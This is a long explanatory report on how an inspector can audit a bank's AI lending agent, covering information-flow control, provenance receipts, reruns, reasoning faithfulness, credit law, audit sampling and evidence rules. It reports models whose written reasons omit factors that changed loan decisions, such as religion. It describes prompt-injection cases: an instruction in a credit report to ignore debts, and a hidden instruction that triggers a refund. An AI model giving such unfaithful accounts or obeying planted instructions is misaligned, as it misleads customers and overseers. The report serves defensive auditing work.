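Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the agent works. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". The lending policy is trusted because the bank wrote it, and the payslip is untrusted because the applicant supplied it. Anything the agent produces using both is also labelled untrusted.

Labels can also list who may read something. If the lending and fraud teams may read the credit report, and the lending and marketing teams may read the application, only the lending team may read a summary of both.

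These labels spread quickly through a language model because any word it writes could depend on anything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which parts it used. The safe rule is therefore to give each output the combined labels of everything the model has read. Once the agent reads the payslip, its later notes, tool calls and letters all count as untrusted.

Labels are therefore more useful to an inspector for ruling out influence than for proving it. If the refusal has no label from a document, the document did not influence it, provided the tracking missed nothing. A label shows only that the document might have influenced the refusal.

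#### Keeping the data away from the planner

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, slow the spread by using two models. One model plans the work but doesn't receive untrusted data, which the system stores under a variable name such as "payslip_1". A second, quarantined model can read the data but has no tools. The planner might, for example, call the second model to extract the gross pay from the payslip, and the system passes the result along without revealing it to the planner.

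In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan as a program before any data arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the system then runs the program and tracks what each value depends on. For the loan, the last lines might be:

```
income = extract_number(payroll_reply)
debts  = extract_number(bureau_reply)
if (debts + 450) / income > 0.40:
    refuse()
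```

For a decision like this, the inspector can use arithmetic to check whether an input affected the result. If the income were $5,200, the result would be 36% and the program wouldn't refuse. But the program wouldn't detect that the payslip disagrees with the payroll service, because the planner didn't include a check for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from settling the plan before seeing the data.

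FIDES is more flexible. Its planner can make further choices as the work proceeds, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The planner can also read a variable's contents, but everything it does afterwards is untrusted.

#### How many tasks still succeed

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's overhead, without attacks, on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that several agents shared. The last column is for an extended version that also tracks untrusted data when one agent passes work to another.

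| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |

Stronger models lost less, so the newest ones may lose even less. But Fable 5's figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the rest. On a separate test about industrial equipment, the extended version cut its success rate from 88% to 68%.

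The extended version exists because labels can be lost when one agent passes text to another. Suppose one agent reads the payslip and sends a second agent the message "Decide this application", with text from the payslip attached. The second agent treats the whole message as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. They also report a gap that other researchers found in CaMeL's tracking. If a program starts with "approve" and switches to "refuse" only when a document's contents require it, an approval can stay labelled as trusted even though the document determined it.

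Success also depends on how often a person is available to approve actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24% of tasks. FIDES, which needed approval only when an action broke its rules, finished 50%, and a version whose planner knew the rules in advance finished 59%.

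The newer version can also have a person approve a document instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of ten actions. At the bank, Ortiz would check the payslip and mark it as trusted. This is quick, but the label is only as reliable as Ortiz's check.

Redesigning the system can reduce the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a real model and measured how many tool calls ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so someone still has to decide when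 it is safe to remove a label.

### Linking each statement to its source

The refusal letter might state that the customer's verified income is $3,900 a month and cite the payroll service. The citation may be correct and the log may be intact, yet the statement could have come from a different run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that ties four things together:

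- the exact words of the statement and their position in the agent's output
- the exact passage in the source, with its position and hash
- the ordered list of events that led to the output
- the version of the source the agent read, and whether it had access to it

A single hash covers all of these, so moving a statement or a citation from one run to another should make the check fail. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such substitutions, and the check caught 1,275. When they moved a statement between records, an ordinary citation kept beside a separate log revealed the change only 18% of the time. Detection rose to 23% when the citation and the log shared a run number, and to 99% with the full receipt. Making and checking a receipt took about 2 milliseconds.

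The receipt proves that the link is intact, but not that the source supports the statement. The simplest support check in the study accepts a statement if at least half of its words appear in the source. It would accept "gross pay is $5,200 a month" when the source reads "gross pay is $3,900 a month". On 384 pairs of statements and sources that people had judged, this check accepted 32% of the unsupported statements. A check that also looks for conflicting numbers, names and negations accepted 7%.

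The design also depends on the recording software keeping accurate records, which is a large assumption when the bank runs that software. Even a well-supported statement may not be the reason for the decision. The letter could cite the payroll figure correctly even if the agent would have refused the loan without that figure.

### Removing one document and running again

The most direct test of influence is to change one input, run the agent many times, and compare the results. One rerun isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

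In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method to explain odd behaviour in language models. In one case, a model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two of its values "max" and "min", although the result could be higher than "max". When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2.

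They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another AI model predict which edits would change the behaviour. The main tests used two fairly small models, but for now a bank would do better to rerun its agent than to rely on tools like these.

#### A worked example

Suppose the inspector runs the lending decision 50 times with the original file, 50 times without the payroll reply, and 50 times without the payslip. With invented results:

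| File | Refusals | Change from original | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 50 (92%) | | |
| Without the payroll reply | 9 of 50 (18%) | −74 points | −87 to −61 |
| Without the payslip | 43 of 50 (86%) | −6 points | −18 to +6 |

For refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* runs, the approximate interval is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

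The payroll reply clearly affected the decision, but the payslip may have had little or no effect. If the payslip's true effect were 6 points, the inspector would need about 420 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

These rates describe how the agent tends to behave, but the customer wants to know about one refusal. At most 18 of every 92 refusals would have happened without the payroll reply, so at least 80% of them depended on it. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the customer's refusal did too.

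#### What can go wrong

Deleting a document can have side effects. If the lending policy requires a payroll check, the agent might refuse because the reply is missing. Replacing $3,900 with $5,200 would better test whether the number mattered.

Removing one document at a time can also miss the influence of documents that support the same decision. If the payslip and the payroll service both gave $3,900, the agent might still refuse after the inspector removed either one, which would make both look irrelevant. The inspector therefore has to remove them both separately and together. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect by averaging what each document adds across all the combinations. Here it would give each document half. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested this method on a simulated failure that occurred only when two steps went wrong together. The method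 assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect, and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step.

Shah's system can also look for the step at which an agent went wrong. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. The agent had already made the decision before the refund call, even though the call looks like the cause. The system reruns the agent from each step. Rerunning from an early step changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The system therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun can still change the outcome. Shah cites a benchmark on which AI models that only read the log identified the right step about 14% of the time.

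Longer runs are harder to test because they soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test that removed the option a web-browsing agent had first chosen. At the next step, the original and changed runs made the same choice only 28% of the time. A lending agent rerun without the payroll reply might likewise ask for bank statements that the log doesn't contain. The inspector also shouldn't let a rerun send real letters or make new credit inquiries.

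*Bridge Evidence* (2026) limits the problem by deleting one document from an agent's search results and replaying the run only from that step, so everything before the change stays identical. For the loan, the inspector could go further and repeat just the final model call, with all the documents already in the prompt. This would miss any effect that a document had on what the agent looked up.

### When a genuine document gives the agent orders

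Prompt injection is difficult to stop because the document that carries it can be genuine. US consumers can add a short statement to their credit file if a dispute with a credit bureau isn't resolved. The bureau could therefore sign a credit report that includes text the applicant wrote. If the applicant wrote an instruction for the agent to ignore the debts listed above it, the signature would be valid, the report would be unaltered and complete, and the agent would still have its proper authority.

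Provenance lets the bank rerun a past decision without the suspicious text and see whether the result changes. The bank can then use the graph to find every other decision that involved the same text. While the agent is running, the bank can also use provenance to block consequential actions that depend on untrusted data.

Blocking works well in tests. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in a standard set when its rules were on. With the rules off, attacks got through, so the labels alone don't stop them. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on websites where attackers had planted instructions. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted the protected one.

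But the website tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and the agent could finish them without reading any untrusted text. A loan decision has to depend on what the applicant submits, so the agent could never decide a loan if the bank blocked every decision based on untrusted data. The bank can instead let the quarantined model extract only a number from each document. A hidden instruction then can't make the agent call a new tool, but it might still make the quarantined model report $9,000 where the payslip shows $5,200. A wrong number is as dangerous as a forged payslip, and the bank has to catch it the same way, by comparing it with another source.

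The initial labels also have to be correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, might justify looser restrictions. That is reasonable for the debt figures in a signed credit report but not for the consumer's statement, so the bank would need to label each field separately. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and they don't prevent a model's ordinary mistakes.

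### Whether the model's written reasoning is the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log may include it. The lending agent might have written "Payroll data shows $3,900, so payments would be 47% of income. Refuse." An inspector would naturally take this as the explanation for the refusal.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this more exactly, requiring that the information in the prompt affect the answer through the written steps. If the model would give the same answer whatever the steps said, it may have written them to justify a choice it had already made.

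In a common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but that study tested only one kind of hint. Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a bank can't assume that a published rate applies to its own agent.

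The evidence closest to the lending case comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026). They asked seven models to act as loan officers and decide 2,500 synthetic applications. To test each factor, they made two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They then looked for factors that changed decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

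Religion was one such factor. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

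The models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may do better. But reading logs isn't enough to catch something like the religion effect, because a difference of 3.7 points would be invisible in any one file, and even 50 reruns would probably miss it. To detect it, the bank has to test the agent on thousands of paired applications.

The *Singapore Consensus* advises developers to log a model's reasoning, which is still worth doing. If the agent wrote that it distrusted the applicant because of their surname, the inspector would have a strong lead. If it cited only income and debts, the inspector could test that explanation by changing those figures. The bank shouldn't present the reasoning as proof that nothing else mattered.

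### Telling the customer why

US law makes this a practical problem for the bank. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must give its principal reasons, and the official commentary requires them to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant didn't meet the bank's internal standards isn't enough. Because the duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, regulators can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

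Regulation B's sample form offers two reasons that could fit this refusal, "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "unable to verify income". A customer with too much debt might ask for a smaller loan, while one whose income the bank couldn't verify might send bank statements.

The inspector can find out which reason is accurate by changing the figures so that the two explanations predict different results. In this table the refusal counts are again invented:

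| Payslip | Payroll service | Payments as a share of payroll income | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 | $3,900 | 47% | 46 of 50 |
| $3,900 | $3,900 | 47% | 47 of 50 |
| $6,100 | $4,800 | 39% | 5 of 50 |

The agent still refuses when the two income figures agree, and usually stops refusing when payments fall below 40% of income, even though the figures are $1,300 apart. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is therefore the accurate reason. If the second row had shown 5 refusals and the last row 45, the disagreement between the figures would have been the better explanation, and a letter citing the customer's debts would have been wrong.

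A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal is based "in whole or in part" on a credit report. The bank must then name the bureau, state that the bureau didn't make the decision, and tell the customer about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The payroll service may also count as a reporting agency. Even if a rerun suggests that a report had little influence, leaving out the notice would be risky, so the sensible policy is to send it whenever a report is in the decision's lineage.

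The bank could avoid much of this testing by letting the agent collect the figures and having ordinary code apply the 40% rule. The code could then record the exact reason for each refusal. The bank would still have to check how the agent chose between the two income figures, and cases the rule doesn't cover would have to go to Ortiz.

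## Reviewing the record after the event

The inspector has looked closely at one refusal, but the lending agent makes 100,000 loan decisions a year. The usual methods for reviewing a firm's decisions were developed for human employees. Reviewers who use them assume that each employee makes few decisions, can answer questions about them and works under a named supervisor. They also assume that the answers help show the employee's intent, and that a sample of files represents the rest.

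### Whom to question

If Ortiz had personally refused the loan, the inspector could ask why the payslip didn't count, then check the answer against the file and colleagues' memories. The inspector can ask the lending agent the same question, but the agent normally keeps no memory of the run, so it would read the old file and write a plausible explanation. Even the reasons a model writes at the time of a decision can omit a factor that changed it, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with applicants' religion.

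Courts have the same difficulty. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) writes that this rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

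Auditors don't rely on answers alone, and under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. In one respect, the agent is easier to question than Ortiz. The inspector can change the payslip figure, rerun the decision 50 times and compare the results, whereas Ortiz could only guess what a different payslip would have led to. This works only if someone has kept the same model available.

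Intent is harder to establish. Fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If the agent writes a false income figure into a file, the inspector has to look for intent among the people around it, by finding out who wrote its instructions, what test results they had seen, and whether they kept it running after complaints. Suppose a manager read a report in March that the agent treated applicants differently by religion, and left the agent running until June. A dated record that the manager opened the report would be better evidence of intent than anything the agent wrote.

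The agent also formally has a named supervisor, Ortiz, who gave it its authority. But other people wrote the lending policy and chose the model, which the vendor trained. The agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, or about 400 each working day, so Ortiz can't answer for each one as a junior loan officer's supervisor might. Ortiz can still answer for the limits on the agent's authority, the tests it passed and the alarms that should have stopped it. The delegation chain shows who set those limits, but the bank remains legally responsible no matter who set them.

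### How many files to read

If a loan officer decides 1,000 applications a year, an inspector who reads 100 of them has seen a tenth of the officer's work. The same 100 files would be a thousandth of the agent's. What matters for finding faults, though, is mostly how common they are. If a share *p* of decisions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains at least one fault is

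1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If 5% of decisions are faulty, 100 files will almost certainly include one, however many decisions the agent makes. Rare faults are a different matter. If one decision in 10,000 is faulty, the chances are:

| Files read | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision, the inspector needs to read about 3/*p* randomly chosen files, where *p* is the share of decisions that are faulty. The number is slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the whole. If exactly 10 of the agent's 100,000 decisions are faulty, about 26,000 files are enough. At half an hour each, reading them would take one person about 13,000 hours, or more than seven years of work.

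A clean sample can also leave many faults undetected. If the inspector reads 100 files and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3%, which would allow nearly 3,000 bad decisions a year.

These sums assume a random sample, which can be a poor choice for an agent. An agent's mistakes tend to cluster because every copy reacts in much the same way to the same conditions, whereas a human officer's mistakes are scattered because people get tired or misread a number. If the bank ran a faulty version for one week, and that version got 5% of its decisions wrong, there would be about 96 bad decisions in the year. A random sample of 100 from the whole year would have only a 9% chance of including one. If the inspector instead read 100 files from each version the bank used, the chance would be over 99%.

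An inspector who suspects a particular cause can find a fault by reading fewer files. Suppose the agent tends to go wrong when the payroll service splits its reply over two pages, and that it got 10 of the 20 such applications wrong last year. If the inspector can search the log for two-page replies, reading four of those 20 files gives a 96% chance of finding a fault. Auditors already select files this way, and the PCAOB's standard mentions items that are unusual or have a history of error. It also warns that the results can't be extended to the rest of the population, so finding two faults in four such files doesn't mean that half of all refusals are wrong.

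### Software that checks every decision

The bank's records are already electronic, so a program can check all of them. Auditors of company accounts increasingly do this. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes auditors running software over every transaction in an account, mostly to identify risks but increasingly to test the transactions themselves. They use it most for revenue, inventory, journal entries, investments and expected losses on loans.

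For the lending agent, a program could recalculate each customer's payments as a share of income and list every refusal where that share was below the bank's 40% limit. It could also look for refusals with no payroll check, letters sent before the decision, and decisions on loans larger than the agent's limit at the time. These checks are simple arithmetic and would take minutes for a year's decisions.

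Other faults take judgement to detect, such as a refusal letter that doesn't give the real reason. A second AI model could read all 100,000 letters, but it would make mistakes. Suppose it catches nine of the 10 faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It would then flag about 1,000 sound decisions along with the nine faulty ones, so a person would have to read about 112 flagged files for each fault found. Without the model, they would have to read about 10,000 files per fault. At ten minutes a file, reading all the flagged files would still take one person about a month.

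Someone also has to test the checking software, for example by planting faulty decisions among the real ones, as the bank could do to test Ortiz. If the software catches all of 60 planted faults, the inspector can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of faults like those. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. If the checker uses the same model as the lending agent, it may miss the same faults, so the inspector should prefer a checker whose model comes from a different developer. No program can detect that an income figure is false by redoing the calculation with the same figure.

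The auditing rules leave much of this to the audit firms. The PCAOB's 2024 changes on technology deliberately did not cover AI or how a firm decides that a tool is fit for use. But in November 2026 its international counterpart, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), published the first of four guides on quality management for AI tools in audits, according to *International News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's accounting institute.

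### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Checking every decision requires a record of every decision, preferably in one place and one format. The US stock market has tried to build such a record, after automated traders acted one afternoon in a way nobody had planned.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell about 600 points in five minutes, leaving it almost 1,000 points down on the day. It regained most of the 600 points in the next twenty minutes. Some shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings on 30 September, nearly five months later.

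The joint findings traced the start of the crash to one investment firm's program, which sold 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. This could happen without anyone intending a crash. The futures exchange disputed how much of the blame belonged to that one sale. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint findings had not mentioned, with placing large orders intending to cancel them, and argued that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year.

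The investigation took so long partly because no single record covered the whole market. Exchanges and brokers kept their own records in different formats, their clocks didn't agree, and many records didn't identify the customer behind an order. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

The CAT works much as an audit trail for agents might. Exchanges and brokers must report each time they receive, change, pass on, cancel or carry out an order, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Identifiers link the reports, so an investigator can follow one order through several firms to the customer. Brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. When one broker sends an order to another, both report it, so any mismatch between their reports shows up. This double reporting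 resembles Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal that each outside service keep its own record of an agent's calls, but the CAT also puts all the records in one database outside the firms.

The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost far more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year in operating costs with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. These figures exclude what thousands of brokers spend preparing their reports.

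People have also fought over who should pay for the CAT. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group challenged its funding plan in federal court. In July 2025 the court struck down the plan but put its decision on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding model in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026). Later that month it cut costs, partly by shortening how long the CAT must keep data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

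In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of the whole system and asked for comments on its funding and on whether existing audit trails still suit the market. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA proposes that the SEC take over the system and pay for it from its own budget. SIFMA's members have an interest in paying less, but they also point to a real governance problem, since the exchanges that run the CAT can pass some of its costs to brokers.

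Even this expensive record omits futures. XBRL International's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes that it covers shares and options, but the $4.1 billion sale and Sarao's orders were both in futures. Investigators of another crash like the one in 2010 would again have to get the futures records elsewhere and match them with the CAT's. The CAT also doesn't record why programs acted, so it would show each order from a trading agent but not the news article or hidden instruction that led to it.

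### The Post Office Horizon cases

A complete record is dangerous if people trust it but have no way to test it. From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to make up any shortfall in the accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting.

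Horizon had faults that could create shortfalls. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

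A tamper-evident log would have exposed changes to old entries, but not errors that Horizon made before it stored a figure.

#### The presumption that computers work

The courts' approach made the errors harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to prove that the computer had worked properly. The rule could be awkward to apply. In 1997, the House of Lords had to decide whether an alcohol reading in a drink-driving case was ruled out because the clock on the breath-testing machine was wrong by more than an hour. The judges held that it wasn't, because the clock had no effect on the reading.

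Parliament repealed section 69 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a simpler approach, according to Computer Weekly. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors therefore don't have to call an engineer as a witness for every phone bill and till receipt.

To rebut the presumption, the sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults in Horizon, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. According to BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, the Post Office could rely on the courts to assume that the system was working. Similarly, a customer who disputes a loan refusal might know that the income figure was wrong, but the bank would have the logs, the error reports and the software.

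Probable Futures, an academic research group, wants prosecutors and software developers to carry the burden of proof. It would also require the prosecution to treat a system's known error rate as evidence that could help the defence. This fits the Horizon cases well, because it would have required the people best able to test the system to do so. But if courts demanded full proof for every record, they would bring back the difficulties of section 69, and defendants could dispute reliable records simply to cause delay. A lighter rule might presume that simple devices work, but require whoever relies on complex software to hand over its error logs before the same presumption applies.

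The UK government's consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) ran from January to April. The government doesn't appear to have published a response, so the presumption that computers work correctly probably still applies.

EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from a body that represents expert witnesses, explains that the ministry wants to change the rule for evidence that software generates, including AI, but not for data that a device merely records. The lending agent's refusal would clearly count as generated. The log entry of the payroll service's reply might count as recorded, and a court would then still presume it correct. Yet the harness that made the entry could have cut the reply short without warning, and such an error can matter as much as one in the agent's own output.

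### How auditors grade electronic records

Auditors start out more sceptical than the English courts and assess how reliable each record is. Under the PCAOB's ranking of sources, electronic records such as an agent's logs are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A payroll reply that the harness saved exactly as it arrived therefore ranks above the agent's summary of it.

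Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors can't make up for weak evidence by collecting more of the same kind. For example, if the bank's administrators can edit the log database, 10,000 entries from it are no more convincing than 100.

The standard also recognises that auditors are not experts in detecting forgeries, and it requires extra checks only when something suggests that a document isn't genuine. This is sensible for paper invoices but riskier for records that a bank could alter without visible traces. A digital signature would help because an auditor can check it with ordinary software, without expertise in forgery.

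The PCAOB only recently began to require auditors to test whether a company has altered electronic data it received from outside, such as the payroll reply, or to test the company's controls over that data. CAQ (2025), which represents US audit firms, warned that some firms were unsure they could comply. In response, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows an auditor to skip this testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has altered the data enough to make it unreliable. The auditor must still understand the source and how the company handled the data.

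This concession could help if the payroll service signs its replies, because an auditor then has a good reason to consider undetected alteration remote. But it could hurt if an auditor reaches the same conclusion about an editable database simply because they trust the bank. The requirement applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' first audits under it will finish in early 2027.

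Most other countries base their auditing rules on the IAASB's international standards, and the IAASB is revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. Auditors must now consider whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft of August 2026, they would have to evaluate it and get evidence of its reliability by testing controls or in another way. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the five attributes of reliable information.

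The draft lets auditors choose which attributes matter for a given check, and doesn't require them to consider the authenticity of every document. However, it would delete a passage in another standard that refers to accepting records as genuine. For the lending agent, an auditor might focus on completeness when counting refusals and on authenticity when relying on a credit report. None of the five attributes covers whether the agent had the authority to act, so the auditor would have to examine that separately.

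The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026. The IAASB chose broad principles over rules for particular technologies, which makes the standard less likely to become outdated but gives auditors no specific instructions on hashes, signatures or agents. The IAASB hopes to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The standard would then apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months later, in 2029.

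### How US courts admit electronic records

If the customer sues the bank in a US federal court, each side has to authenticate its records by giving enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that they are what that side claims. This is a low standard. Two rules added in December 2017 let a party meet it with a written certificate, so no witness has to come to court just to introduce the records.

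Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system produces. The head of the bank's IT department could certify that the logging system gives accurate results and that it produced the log of the refusal. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A technician could certify that the copy given to the customer's lawyer has the same hash as the file on the bank's server. The other side must have notice of either certificate and can object to it.

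Neither certificate resolves the main weaknesses of the log. The hash shows that the copy matches the bank's file as it was on the day of copying, but not that the file was unchanged before then. The IT department's certificate comes from the party that could have altered the log. A log receipt from an independent transparency service would be stronger evidence of the file's history, and the service could provide its own certificate.

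Certificates also don't show that an AI system's conclusions are reliable. Furman's report repeats a warning from the notes to Rule 902(13) that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. An older provision, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate machine output by showing that the process gives an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability, and examines federal decisions from 2020 to April 2026 to assess the effect of repealing the rule.

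#### Proposed Rule 707

Expert witnesses must show that their methods are reliable. A party might avoid this requirement by submitting an AI system's opinion directly, or through an employee who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying the same standard to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

The rule's effect on the lending case would depend on why the bank submitted the record. If the bank wanted to prove only that its agent refused the loan at 10:04, the log would be a record of an event and the rule wouldn't apply. If the bank used the agent's assessment to prove that the customer couldn't afford the loan, the assessment would be like an expert's opinion, and the bank would have to show that it was reliable.

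The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought courts were already admitting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

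In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. Its redraft covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side and, normally, an expert who can explain how the system works. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as tests that show a low error rate. The draft notes would also have judges look at which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A bank with a complete log and a model that gives repeatable results could answer these questions much more easily.

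The rule may never take effect. In June the committee above Furman's also declined to act and sent the draft back for more study, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

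The same committee has drafted, but not proposed, a rule on deepfakes. Someone who claims that generative AI fabricated a piece of evidence would first have to offer evidence of this. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfake issues, so the committee has decided to wait. The first step makes sense for a video, which any expert can examine. A customer who suspected that the bank had rerun its agent to produce a better-looking log would find that step harder, because the bank would hold the evidence, as the Post Office did.

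### What a late review can achieve

Review after the event deters misconduct only if the people who configure the agent face a high enough chance of discovery. Suppose a bank saves $100,000 by letting its agent skip payroll checks. If inspectors have a 1% chance of discovering this, the fine has to exceed $10 million before the bank can expect to lose money by skipping the checks. If they have a 50% chance, a fine above $200,000 is enough. Full-population checks and outside records raise the chance of discovery, so they can deter misconduct as effectively as very large fines.

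A good record also lets a bank find and reconsider every refusal that relied on a credit bureau's mistake. Without it, only customers who complained would get a second decision. Other firms can learn from a failure too, and even a partial reconstruction can be useful. After the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010, more than three months before investigators published their findings.

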